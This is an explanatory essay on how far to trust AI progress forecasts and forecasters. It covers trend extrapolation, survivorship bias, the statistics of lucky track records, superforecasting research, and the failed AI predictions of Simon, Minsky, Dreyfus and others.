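Applying the results to AI takes some care, because few of these technologies resemble it. About three-quarters of Farmer and Lafond's 53 are chemicals or metals, many of which became 5% to 10% cheaper each year. The fastest to improve was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of 2.3 a year. Time horizons grew by a factor of 3.3 a year on METR's original trend and have recently grown about tenfold a year. Technologies in the sample that improved faster also varied more in their progress from year to year, so forecasts for AI are probably less reliable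 than for most of the sample. Task length is also a different kind of quantity from cost in dollars.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts also became more accurate when they used more years of past data, as one would expect if rates of improvement stay roughly constant. That would favour using METR's whole record since 2019 over its steeper recent part. But in 2025 and 2026, forecasts from the whole record were too low and less accurate than those from the recent part. AI's pace of improvement seems to have changed more than a typical technology's, which is a reason to expect larger errors in both directions.

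### Trends that broke and plateaus called too early

The airspeed record had been rising for about seventy years when the SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, reached a speed in July 1976 that no piloted jet has officially beaten. By Lindy's rule, the trend then had an 88% chance of lasting at least another ten years. Alexander thinks a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted the trend's end, but they would have needed to know about engines and budgets rather than how old the trend was.

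Computer processors are a more recent example. Intel's 8086 chip of 1978 ran at 5 megahertz, meaning its clock ticked five million times a second. By 2004, Intel's Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 760 times as fast. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips reached about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts, because faster chips became too hot to cool. If clock speeds had kept growing at the 1978 to 2004 pace, they would have passed 600 gigahertz by 2024.

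Yet computing power kept growing. Manufacturers continued to fit more transistors on each chip and used them to build several processors side by side. Anyone who extrapolated clock speed in 2004 would have been badly wrong, as would anyone who took the end of that trend to mean that computers had stopped improving.

People also predict plateaus that don't arrive. For years, as Alexander recounts, each edition of the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* projected that solar installations would level off almost at once, and each year they kept growing. The agency has a partial excuse, since it calls these projections scenarios based on existing policies, not forecasts. But many readers used them as forecasts, and nearly all the errors were too low.

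United Nations projections of birth rates have had a similar problem. In countries where birth rates were falling, the UN repeatedly predicted that the decline would soon slow, but the rates kept falling at about the same speed. South Korea's rate may have levelled off in 2025, while Colombia's and Chile's were still falling. The decline had to slow eventually, since a birth rate can't fall below zero, but knowing this didn't tell the demographers when it would happen.

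We can't infer from these four cases whether trends break more often than they outlast predictions of their end. Writers choose them because they are striking. Anyone could extend either list, but its length would mostly reflect how hard the writer had looked.

### The trends that people plot

Survivorship bias affects trends as well as forecasters. People rarely draw a chart of something that improved for seven years and then stopped, unless they are writing about failure. Steady progress in technologies such as transistors and solar panels became famous because it lasted.

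Suppose 100 technologies have each improved steadily for seven years. Over the next five years 60 of them stall, and the other 40 keep improving for decades. A writer who looks back twenty years later and plots only the technologies that are still improving will find that extending the line at year seven would have worked every time, although it would have worked for only 40% of the original group.

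The hindcasting studies are much better than a collection of famous charts, but their samples were also filtered. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, measured in a unit that kept the same function throughout. These requirements are reasonable, but they exclude any product that failed after six years. The researchers hoped that with many separate data sets, any biases would be random and would largely cancel out. That may be true of measurement errors, but excluding short-lived products biases the whole sample in the same direction.

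Farmer and Lafond also started from whatever data were available, which gave them 66 technologies. They removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, sugar and maize. This made sense for a study of technologies that improve, but a forecaster could not have applied the same filter, because it uses data from after the date of the forecast. A technology that improved for ten years and then lost its gains could be excluded, along with the forecasts about it that would have been wrong. The basic results held when Farmer and Lafond left out various parts of their data, but that doesn't show what would happen if they added technologies that had stalled.

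Another limit is that much of their chemical data comes from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so many of the series stop around then. This is partly an advantage, because those series ended when the book was published, whether the products succeeded or failed. But it also means they miss the rise in oil prices, which roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Many of the chemicals are made from oil or gas, so this was the event most likely to have broken their trends.

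Including trends that have already ended can reduce the problem. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* tests its forecasting model on gas turbines, nuclear power and mobile phones, whose spread around the world is largely complete. This shows whether a method can detect the end of a rise as well as its middle.

Charts of AI progress are subject to a similar selection bias. Forecasters who expect rapid progress tend to choose a measure that is still climbing, and those who expect a plateau can usually find a test on which scores have stalled. It would be fairer to compare AI with every technology that had improved quickly for about seven years, including those that then stopped improving and that nobody now plots. Neither group of researchers had a list of such technologies, so they probably underestimated the errors of extrapolation somewhat, by an amount that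 can't be calculated from their data.

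## Why is a correct forecast weak evidence of foresight?

Famous forecasters, like famous trends, are a selected sample, because interviewers seek out the ones who guessed right. To judge how much their success means, we need to know how many people would have been right by luck and how many separate things each forecaster got right.

### Five right answers out of five

Suppose 1,000 people answer five independent yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each person has a (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of getting all five right, so about 31 people will have a perfect record without knowing anything about the questions.

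Now suppose that 5% of the 1,000 have real skill and answer correctly 80% of the time, while the other 950 still toss coins. On average:

- Of the 50 skilled people, 0.8⁵, or about 33%, get all five right. That makes 16.4 people.
- Of the 950 guessers, 1 in 32 get all five right. That makes 29.7 people.

Skilled people therefore hold 16.4 of the 46.1 perfect records, or about 36%. A perfect record is evidence of skill, since it raises the probability from 5% to 36%, but someone who has one is still more likely to be a guesser.

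Likelihood ratios give the same answer faster. A skilled person is 1.6 times as likely as a guesser to get a question right (0.8/0.5) and 0.4 times as likely to get it wrong (0.2/0.5). These ratios multiply when the questions are independent. The prior odds that a person is skilled are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19.

| Record | Likelihood ratio | Chance of skill |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 1 | 5% |
| 5 right out of 5, all from one bet | 1.6 | 8% |
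| 5 right out of 5, from two bets | 2.6 | 12% |
| 5 right out of 5, independent | 10.5 | 36% |
| 10 right out of 10, independent | 110 | 85% |
| 8 right out of 10, independent | 6.9 | 27% |
| 5 right out of 10, independent | 0.11 | 0.6% |

A forecaster with five hits and five misses is almost certainly guessing. But if everyone has forgotten the misses, the record looks like five out of five, and the forecaster appears about sixty times more likely to be skilled than they are.

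The 5% share of skilled forecasters is invented, and the result depends on it. If the share were 20%, five independent correct forecasts would raise the chance that a forecaster is skilled to 72%.

### When all five answers follow from one bet

Suppose the five questions are whether AI will reach particular scores on five benchmarks by December. A forecaster who believes progress will be fast says yes to all five. If progress is fast, all five answers are right, but they count as only one correct forecast, so the likelihood ratio is 1.6 instead of 10.5, and the chance of skill rises from 5% to only about 8%. Perfect records also become common. If each guesser tosses a single coin to choose between "fast" and "slow", about 475 guessers and 40 skilled people will get everything right.

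Many AI forecasts are correlated in this way, because the same few models are run on all the tests and a better model usually scores higher on most of them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which about half the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research and the rest covered topics such as cyberattacks, revenue and public opinion. Epoch AI thinks the survey tracks something like a single "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI automates AI research and capabilities surge. Someone who holds that view can use it to answer most of the questions.

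AI forecasts are still partly independent of one another, however. Someone who has predicted fast progress every year since 2020 has taken a new risk each year, because the trend could have stopped at any point. Some forecasts, such as those about revenue, also depend on more than the speed of progress, since a forecaster can be right about what models will do but wrong about what customers will pay. The true figure for a typical run of five hits is probably between 8% and 36%, and nearer the lower end if all five hits are benchmark scores from the same year.

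Correlation also means that a forecaster's luck can turn on everything at once. In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini warned an audience at the International Monetary Fund of a housing crash and a nasty recession in the United States. He was right and became famous. Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, looked at what Roubini predicted next:

- In October 2008, that the government would have to close the markets for a week or two. They stayed open.
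- In January 2009, that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year. It ended the year just under $80.
- In March 2009, that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year. It closed above 1,115.

The famous hit and the three misses all seem to come from one expectation that things would get worse, which was right during the collapse and wrong in the recovery. Keohane picked the misses to make a point, so neither they nor the hit amount to a track record. But they illustrate a risk for anyone whose AI forecasts all assume fast progress, or all assume a stall, because such a record looks excellent only until the pace changes.

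### Denrell and Fang on calling extreme events

The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Roubini's success may therefore be weak evidence of foresight, even though he predicted something hardly anyone else expected, which seems harder to put down to luck than five right answers to ordinary questions.

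Their formal model depends on base rates, or how often something happens in a class of similar cases. Extreme outcomes are rare, so someone who considers all the available information seldom predicts one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to a promising signal predict extremes more often, so they also get more of them right.

For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 new products will become hits. Test audiences love 8 of the 10 hits, but they also love 99 of the 990 flops. So 8 of the 107 products they love, or about 7.5%, will become hits.

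| Forecaster | Hits predicted | Predicted hits that happen | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the base rate | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Trusts the audience | 107 | 8 | 101 |

The forecaster who trusts the audience makes ten times as many mistakes, but is the only one who predicted any of the hits. A magazine that wants to interview someone who predicted a hit can therefore only choose that forecaster.

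Making more mistakes doesn't always mean making worse decisions. If each hit repaid fifty times the stake, someone who placed equal bets on all 107 products would stake 107 units and get back 400. An investor who knew the odds would therefore make the same bets as the one who overreacted. So getting rich from a prediction doesn't show that the person thought it was likely, or that they should have thought so.

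Denrell and Fang ran two laboratory experiments, and the results fitted the model. According to *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), a Harvard Business Review interview with Denrell, people whose wild bets succeeded were on average the worst predictors. Warwick Business School, where Denrell taught, reports that the people who made wild predictions had a higher tolerance for risk and for standing apart from others.

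Denrell and Fang then tested the idea on professionals, using Wall Street Journal surveys from July 2002 to July 2005. Every six months, the newspaper had around 50 economists forecast figures such as growth, inflation and unemployment. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast or an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. They then compared how often each economist correctly predicted extreme outcomes with that economist's overall accuracy.

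Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. One analyst correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, but had the worst overall record, with an average error of 41.5% compared with 17.4% for the others.

Sung Won Sohn, who ran a financial company, ranked first in the survey after correctly predicting high inflation for 2005. Sohn had visited a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and concluded that people must have money to spend. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous surveys.

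A reviewer on the trading blog Daily Speculations objected that the data covered only three years and were already old. The short period is a serious weakness, because the surveys ran at most seven times in those years and the United States had no recession or financial crisis. Economists who habitually expected disaster would have looked better in a sample that included 2008.

Denrell and Fang found a correlation of 0.53 between calling extremes correctly and average error. The reviewer also objected to this measure, and thought some such correlation would arise by chance. This is partly right. Anyone who makes many extreme forecasts will get a few of them right and will also have large errors, whatever their reasons. But this is the mechanism Denrell and Fang proposed, so it doesn't undermine their warning about people with a few spectacular hits. It does mean we can't tell from the survey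 why those economists made extreme forecasts. The correlation also accounts for only about 28% of the variation in error, so some bold forecasters may still be good.

Denrell goes further than the data support when he says that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". How much they signal depends on how predictable the outcome was. If the audiences in the example had loved every hit and only one flop, a careful forecaster would have predicted the hits too. Denrell distinguishes sprinting, where the winner has to be fast, from share trading and start-ups, where results vary a lot for reasons other than skill. In this respect, AI in 2015 was surely closer to start-ups than to sprinting.

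He also defends people who fail to foresee a success. Those who thought the Beatles would flop were probably sensible, given what anyone knew at the time. Many people who doubted ten years ago that AI would soon matter may have been sensible too. But their mistake is easy to defend afterwards only if they gave AI a small chance, such as 5%, rather than dismissing it.

### Who checks forecasts, and when

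People usually wait until an event has happened to ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that if the public evaluates forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy.

If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, an honest forecaster gives it 10% every year, while an alarmist might give it 90%. In the years when it happens, the honest forecaster's Brier score is 0.81 and the alarmist's is a nearly perfect 0.01. But averaged over all years, the honest forecaster scores 0.09 and the alarmist 0.73. As *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes, exaggerating doesn't harm the forecaster while the event fails to happen, because nobody checks the forecasts during that time.

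People also check AI forecasts selectively. After a startling new model appears, they look up who predicted it, but after a quiet few months hardly anyone looks up who had predicted a breakthrough. The same habit could just as easily favour sceptics. If investment in AI collapsed next year, journalists would look for people who had called it a bubble, but few would count how many years in a row those people had said so.

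Contests can reward boldness even when the organisers score every question. A forecaster who correctly gives each of ten events a 70% chance can't get a Brier score below 0.09, where zero is perfect. A rival who says 100% every time has a worse expected score, 0.30 against 0.21, but gets zero if all ten events happen. In a large field, somebody's reckless guesses are likely to turn out right. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns that with 200 forecasters and ten questions, the top three may owe as much to luck as to skill, and that being closer to the true probability can reduce the chance of winning.

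### Mutual funds

Fund managers have long, exact records, and investors want to know which managers are skilled. Zweig (2015), in *Can You See the Future?*, reported that three-quarters of American stock funds had failed to beat the market over the previous decade. One way to tell whether the other quarter were skilled or lucky is to check whether funds that did well in one period also did well in the next.

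Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann, Roger Ibbotson and Stephen Ross showed in 1992 that this test can go wrong if failed funds have dropped out of the data. Suppose that each year 100 bold funds finish 20 points above or below the market at random, and 100 cautious funds finish 2 points above or below it. Any fund that falls 20 points behind closes, and its record disappears. After two years, about 25 bold funds remain, and each has beaten the market by 20 points twice. In the surviving data, the leaders in the first year are also the leaders in the second, although no manager has any skill.

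Forecasters present the same problem as the funds. People who made bold predictions about AI and were wrong tend to leave the conversation, or at least stop mentioning the predictions. The bold forecasters who remain therefore look consistently right, while cautious forecasters have mediocre records.

In 1997 Mark Carhart published a study of American stock funds from 1962 to 1993, including funds that had closed. Funds that did well one year tended to do better the next, but costs and the shares the funds happened to hold explained almost all of this. Shares that have risen over the past year tend to keep rising for a while, so a fund that owned last year's winners often had another good year without any skill on its manager's part. The main pattern left unexplained was that the worst funds kept doing badly.

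A forecaster who correctly predicted fast AI progress in 2023 and again in 2024 is like a fund that kept its winning shares. The forecaster may have had excellent reasons, but the second prediction came true partly because the forecaster kept the same view while the trend continued.

### How AI selects its prophets

Most of AI's best-known forecasters bet early on scaling, the idea that models keep getting better as companies train larger ones with more computation, and some bet their careers on it. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), the former journalist Dylan Matthews recalls a 2015 conference of effective altruists, a movement trying to find how to do the most good. There he met Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the AI safety group Redwood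 Research. Matthews wrote a sceptical article about the movement's interest in AI. He now thinks he was wrong, and trusts this community's predictions "much, much more" than he did.

He has good reasons for some of that trust. The conference took place in the summer of 2015, before OpenAI existed, and most computer scientists didn't expect deep learning to get so far. Being right then was harder than in 2023, when anyone could try ChatGPT.

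But Matthews also says he can't remember everyone he talked to, and the three people he names all became prominent. Other groups were making equally strange predictions about other technologies. He mentions the Extropians, an earlier movement of futurists, as a case where this kind of speculation went badly wrong. If twenty such groups each bet on a different technology, one of them could easily be right by luck, and people would write about that one. Members of a group also influence each other, so a hundred members who share a correct belief are much weaker evidence than a hundred people who reached it independently.

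A career bet also differs from a forecast, because someone who gave transformative AI a 10% chance might reasonably have spent a career on it, just as the investor might reasonably back products that will probably flop. Matthews says the people he met shared an openness to the idea that AI could be hugely important. They deserve credit for that, but we can't infer from it how well they estimate dates.

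Money and power then reinforced the selection. Investors backed the companies that scaled up their models, and the founders of those companies became the people journalists and governments ask about the future. Denrell, Liu and Maslach study this sort of process in *Underdogs and One-Hit Wonders* (2023). Success tends to make further success more likely, which can change how strongly each success indicates competence. A founder who was right about scaling once could raise money, buy chips and hire researchers, and would then have been more likely to succeed again even without further insight.

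Company leaders also help to make their own forecasts come true, and they see models months before anyone else does. Their forecasts for next year are therefore worth listening to, but these advantages are little help in predicting 2035, because nobody has seen the models that will exist then.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 predictions from political experts over two decades. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that the experts whom journalists and officials consulted most were more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. This may be because fame makes forecasters worse or because worse forecasters are more likely to become famous. The correlation is modest, and Tetlock's experts weren't forecasting AI.

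Some selection happens when people choose a field, before any of their forecasts can be checked. AI Impacts, a research group, argued that optimists about AI are more likely to go into the field, so experts probably expect human-level AI too soon, perhaps by decades. The argument is plausible, but most computer scientists have underestimated AI progress so far, which is a reason not to infer too much from selection alone.

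Checking different forecasters can lead to opposite conclusions about how accurate forecasts are. Matthews picked two forecasters whose judgment he trusts and found that their predictions for 2025 were very accurate. *2025 in AI predictions* gathered notable predictions more widely and found that most had overestimated AI's progress. Neither sample was random, and *2025 in AI predictions* noted that people who make such predictions tend to expect a lot from AI.

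### Skill exists and can last

Forecasting does involve some skill. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran as part of a tournament for American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics over the next year. Each year, the researchers named the top 2% "superforecasters" and followed them through the next year.

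Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, about 2% would have made the top 2% again, and luck can't explain a difference that large. Among all forecasters, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65.

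The researchers helped the superforecasters by putting them in teams with each other. Teams in the tournament were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, found that for two years in a row the group did not fall back towards the average, despite expectations, and this was probably due in part to the teams. But the correlation of 0.65 covers forecasters in general, most of whom never joined an elite team.

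Other measures suggest that skill lasts, but less strongly. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between forecasters' ranks in successive seasons, so someone who ranked far above average in one season would typically rank a little under half as far above it in the next. In prediction markets, where people bet against each other, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18. Randomly splitting the same forecasters' questions into two halves gave a much higher correlation, 0.75, but both halves covered the same period, so a general outlook that happened to suit those years would have helped with both.

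Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, tested how soon a volunteer's record in a later tournament could predict their accuracy on the remaining questions. After about 20 questions had resolved, past performance was a better guide than intelligence tests, thinking style and political knowledge. Part of that advantage came from effort rather than accuracy. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts people had made, including revisions, predicted their later accuracy better than their accuracy so far did. This suggests that two or three correct forecasts are a weak reason to trust an AI forecaster.

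These studies all concern questions that resolve within about a year. Kokotajlo notes that the project's data don't directly show whether anyone can predict advanced AI. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Proven skill at forecasting a year ahead therefore doesn't establish skill at longer ranges.

### What to look for in a record

The number of independent questions matters most, and it needs to be larger than most people would guess. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, luck makes the gap between their average Brier scores over N questions vary with a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. With δ = 0.1 and 100 questions, this limit is 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 would be hard to attribute to luck.

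Differences in skill can easily be too small to detect from a few forecasts. If one forecaster always knows the true probability and another is always off by 0.1, the expected gap in their Brier scores is 0.1², or 0.01. It takes 400 independent questions for that gap to reach two standard deviations. If the second forecaster is always off by 0.2, it takes about 100. Few people have published 100 scored forecasts about AI, and the effective number is even smaller because AI questions are correlated.

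A shorter record can still be informative if it has the right features:

- It is complete, and the forecaster wrote down each forecast before the outcome. It also helps if someone else chose the questions, because forecasters who choose their own can pick the easy ones.
- It gives probabilities, so that readers can check the forecaster's calibration.
- It beats a simple rule, such as extending the trend line.
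- It contains hits that a single bet can't explain. A person who expected fast progress in mathematics and slow progress in some other field, and was right about both, has passed two tests.
- It continues to be good after the forecaster became known for it. The hits that made a person famous are the ones that luck is most likely to have inflated, while later forecasts are a fresh test.
- It covers the same range as the new forecast. Accuracy about next year's benchmarks is only weak evidence about the 2030s.

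Very few records in AI have all of these, and sceptics' records are no better on average than enthusiasts'. But a weak record doesn't make a forecast false. In the example with 1,000 people, a person chosen at random has a 51.5% chance of getting the next question right. The chance is 61% for someone with five independent correct forecasts, and 52% for someone whose five correct forecasts all came from a single bet. Suspecting that a record was due to luck moves the estimate back towards 51.5%, but never below it.

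This is true even of the forecaster who trusted the test audiences and made 101 mistakes. Only 7.5% of the products that forecaster picked became hits, but that is still more than seven times the rate for products in general. Showing that a famous AI forecaster may just have been lucky gives us a reason to judge their next forecast as if a stranger had made it, but the argument for that forecast may still be good.

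## Do the failed predictions of earlier decades count against today's?

Sceptics about AI forecasts often cite the record of the whole field rather than one person's. Since the 1950s, well-known researchers have predicted human-level AI within a few decades, and so far each date has passed without it. Inferring from this that today's forecasters must be wrong too is an induction, just like inferring that AI will keep improving because it always has.

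### The best-known misses

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, supplied the most quoted examples. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, he said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years later than he predicted. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that Simon and Newell were extremely well informed.

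Simon also wrote that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many accounts, including RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020), date this to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, if the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. The context makes Simon's economic forecast more modest, but it doesn't make his technical forecast any less wrong.

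The British mathematician I. J. Good changed his forecast several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he thought it "more probable than not that, within the twentieth century," someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual task. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years.

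Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1967 that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would be beyond machines. He expected researchers to have "substantially solved" the problem of creating AI by then.

An even bolder prediction attributed to Minsky may not be his. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted him as promising a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the title, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach was certainly careless. He misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagined that the robot might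 explore the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. The quotation spread anyway. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) but gave the range as three to fifteen years, apparently because Darrach had also quoted Minsky's colleagues as asking for fifteen.

Among these early forecasters, the roboticist Hans Moravec most resembles today's, because he extrapolated a trend. According to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, he was confident in 1988 that exponential growth would lead to computers with "humanlike abilities by around 2010". Muehlhauser explains that forecasters of this kind estimated the human brain's computing power and worked out when computers would match it. Computing power kept growing, but humanlike abilities didn't arrive with it. Moravec's mistake was to infer abilities from computing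 power. The same kind of step, from a measured quantity to an ability, is the weakest one when someone infers from a time horizon that AI can replace a programmer.

### Sceptics were wrong too

Dreyfus was AI's best-known critic, and people still mock him for writing in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". He was describing the programs of the day, and RealClearHistory grants that he was right at the time.

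Dreyfus's predictions did worse. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he sorted intelligent activities into four kinds and judged how well digital computers could imitate each. He classed chess and go as "amenable to only a small extent" and the use of natural language as "totally intractable". He wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", although he conceded that for finite games such as chess the obstacle was only practical. A program called MacHack later beat him at chess. He reported the defeat in his 1972 book, but thought that the program seemed to have "reached a point of saturation", as he would expect from the limits of digital computers. Digital computers now beat the best human players at chess and go, and run language models that write fluent prose.

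The chess master Adriaan de Groot also said in 1964 that he did not have much hope that chess programs would improve substantially. Seymour Papert of MIT was less pessimistic about computers and criticized Dreyfus in his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. It has a section called "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by one called "Nor Can Dreyfus".

Dreyfus was much better on the methods of his own time. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's 1965 report unconvincing but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus also explained why programs built on explicit rules would struggle with ambiguous everyday problems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI prediction case study 2* called him a "baseline predictor" who always gives the same answer, but someone who only repeats "no" can't get such an explanation right by luck.

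### How optimistic the field really was

Muehlhauser investigated whether AI researchers had been as uniformly overoptimistic as people say. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that many people didn't share it even then. Most early publications gave no forecast of human-level AI, perhaps because researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. When Minsky offered to bet in 1961 that an existing computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked whether he would live that long.

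The best evidence is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of those who said when computers would show adult human-level intelligence, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. Computers had not reached that level by 2022, so the most common answer was right.

After about 1973, few experts said human-level AI might arrive soon. The boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn each other against promising too much.

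In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the first systematic study of predictions that gave dates for AI. A later summary, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), reports that the dates were "all over the map" and did not converge, and that experts' dates looked no different from other people's.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* used a later version of the same collection. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead. However, all six from before 1980 gave less than 30 years, the median for the collection. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. That calculation treats the six as independent, which is doubtful, since Minsky said in 1961 that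 he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view. The 1972 survey is evidence against greater early optimism, because its median of 50 years was longer than those of most of the ten surveys since 2005, although it apparently offered no choices between 20 and 50 years.

The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of its 65 forecasts came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The similarity between experts and non-experts may therefore reflect who the collectors knew more than how experts in general make forecasts.

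### What a list of failures leaves out

Lists of failed predictions are selected samples, like lists of famous successes. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions sorts its entries into "falsified" and "open". It has no category for predictions that came true, so every settled entry would be a failure however good AI forecasters were. It also attributes the disputed 1970 quotation to Minsky.

Some entries aren't clear failures. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" by the end of the century, so he allowed a real chance that none would be built. If he meant 60%, his Brier score was 0.36, which is poor but much better than the 0.81 of someone who said 90%. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton claimed that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Archive also counts this as false, because the number of radiologists has grown. Hinton's advice to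 stop training radiologists was certainly bad, but the number of radiologists doesn't show how well software can read a scan.

Even a complete list of failed predictions would make forecasters seem to have expected AI sooner than they did. Suppose that 30 people in 1980, another 30 in 1990 and another 30 in 2000 predicted when AI would arrive, and that in each group ten said in 10 years, ten said in 20 and ten said in 30. By the end of 2010, 60 of the 90 predictions have failed. Half of those 60 are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of the original 90, because the dates of many longer predictions haven't arrived yet.

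AI Impacts used a similar example to criticise Armstrong and Sotala, who had found that failed predictions looked much like the whole collection and inferred that recent predictions were probably just as flawed. If forecasters' habits had stayed the same, the failed predictions should have forecast noticeably shorter waits for AI than the rest. But AI Impacts accepts that the direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 is some evidence against current methods.

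People joke that AI is always twenty years away. Forecasters who give the same answer every decade are sometimes ignoring evidence, but AI Impacts notes that some reasonable beliefs also give the same answer as time passes. For example, someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year will put the median arrival date about 23 years away, whether the year is 1970, 1990 or 2010.

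### An event that can happen only once

Whenever human-level AI first arrives, all predictions of earlier dates will have been wrong. Everyone who predicted a date up to 2026 was mistaken whether it arrives in 2030, in 2130 or never. These failures are certain under all three hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio between any two of the hypotheses is 1.

A commenter on *Memetic Judo #1*, a post about arguments against AI risk, suggested a comparison with Fermat's last theorem. Everyone who claimed to have proved it before Andrew Wiles was wrong. That long record of failure was a good reason to check Wiles's 1993 proof carefully, and mathematicians did find a gap in it. But they had to read the proof to find the gap, and Wiles repaired it the following year.

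The years that have passed without human-level AI rule out early arrival dates, so they are evidence even though the failed predictions are not. Suppose that in 1959 someone gave a 50% chance to human-level AI arriving between 1960 and 2059, spread evenly at 0.5% a year, and 50% to its arriving later or never. By the end of 2026, 67 of those years have passed without it. The remaining 33 years originally had a total chance of 16.5%, and "later or never" had 50%, so the chance of arrival by 2059 is now 16.5/(16.5 + 50), or about 25%.

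The long wait since 1959 has halved the chance that AI will reach human level by 2059, but it has raised the chance of arrival in any particular remaining year, such as 2030, from 0.5% to 0.75%. Both changes would be the same if nobody had ever made a prediction.

A naive way to turn past failures into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, the general form of his answer to the urn problem. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If there have been no successes in n trials, the chance of at least one in the next m is m/(n + m + 1). The result depends on what counts as a trial:

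| Trials without a success | Number | What the rule gives |
|---|---|---|
| Closed predictions in the Archive from before 2018 | 17 | 5% that the next prediction comes true |
| Years since AI's founding workshop in 1956 | 70 | 12% for human-level AI within ten years |
| Years since deep learning's breakthrough in 2012 | 14 | 40% for human-level AI within ten years |

Counting predictions is the worst choice, because many of them concern the same event. Good alone could contribute four failures. If another hundred people had predicted human-level AI by 2000, the rule would give the next prediction a less than 1% chance of being right, even though nobody would have learned anything more about AI.

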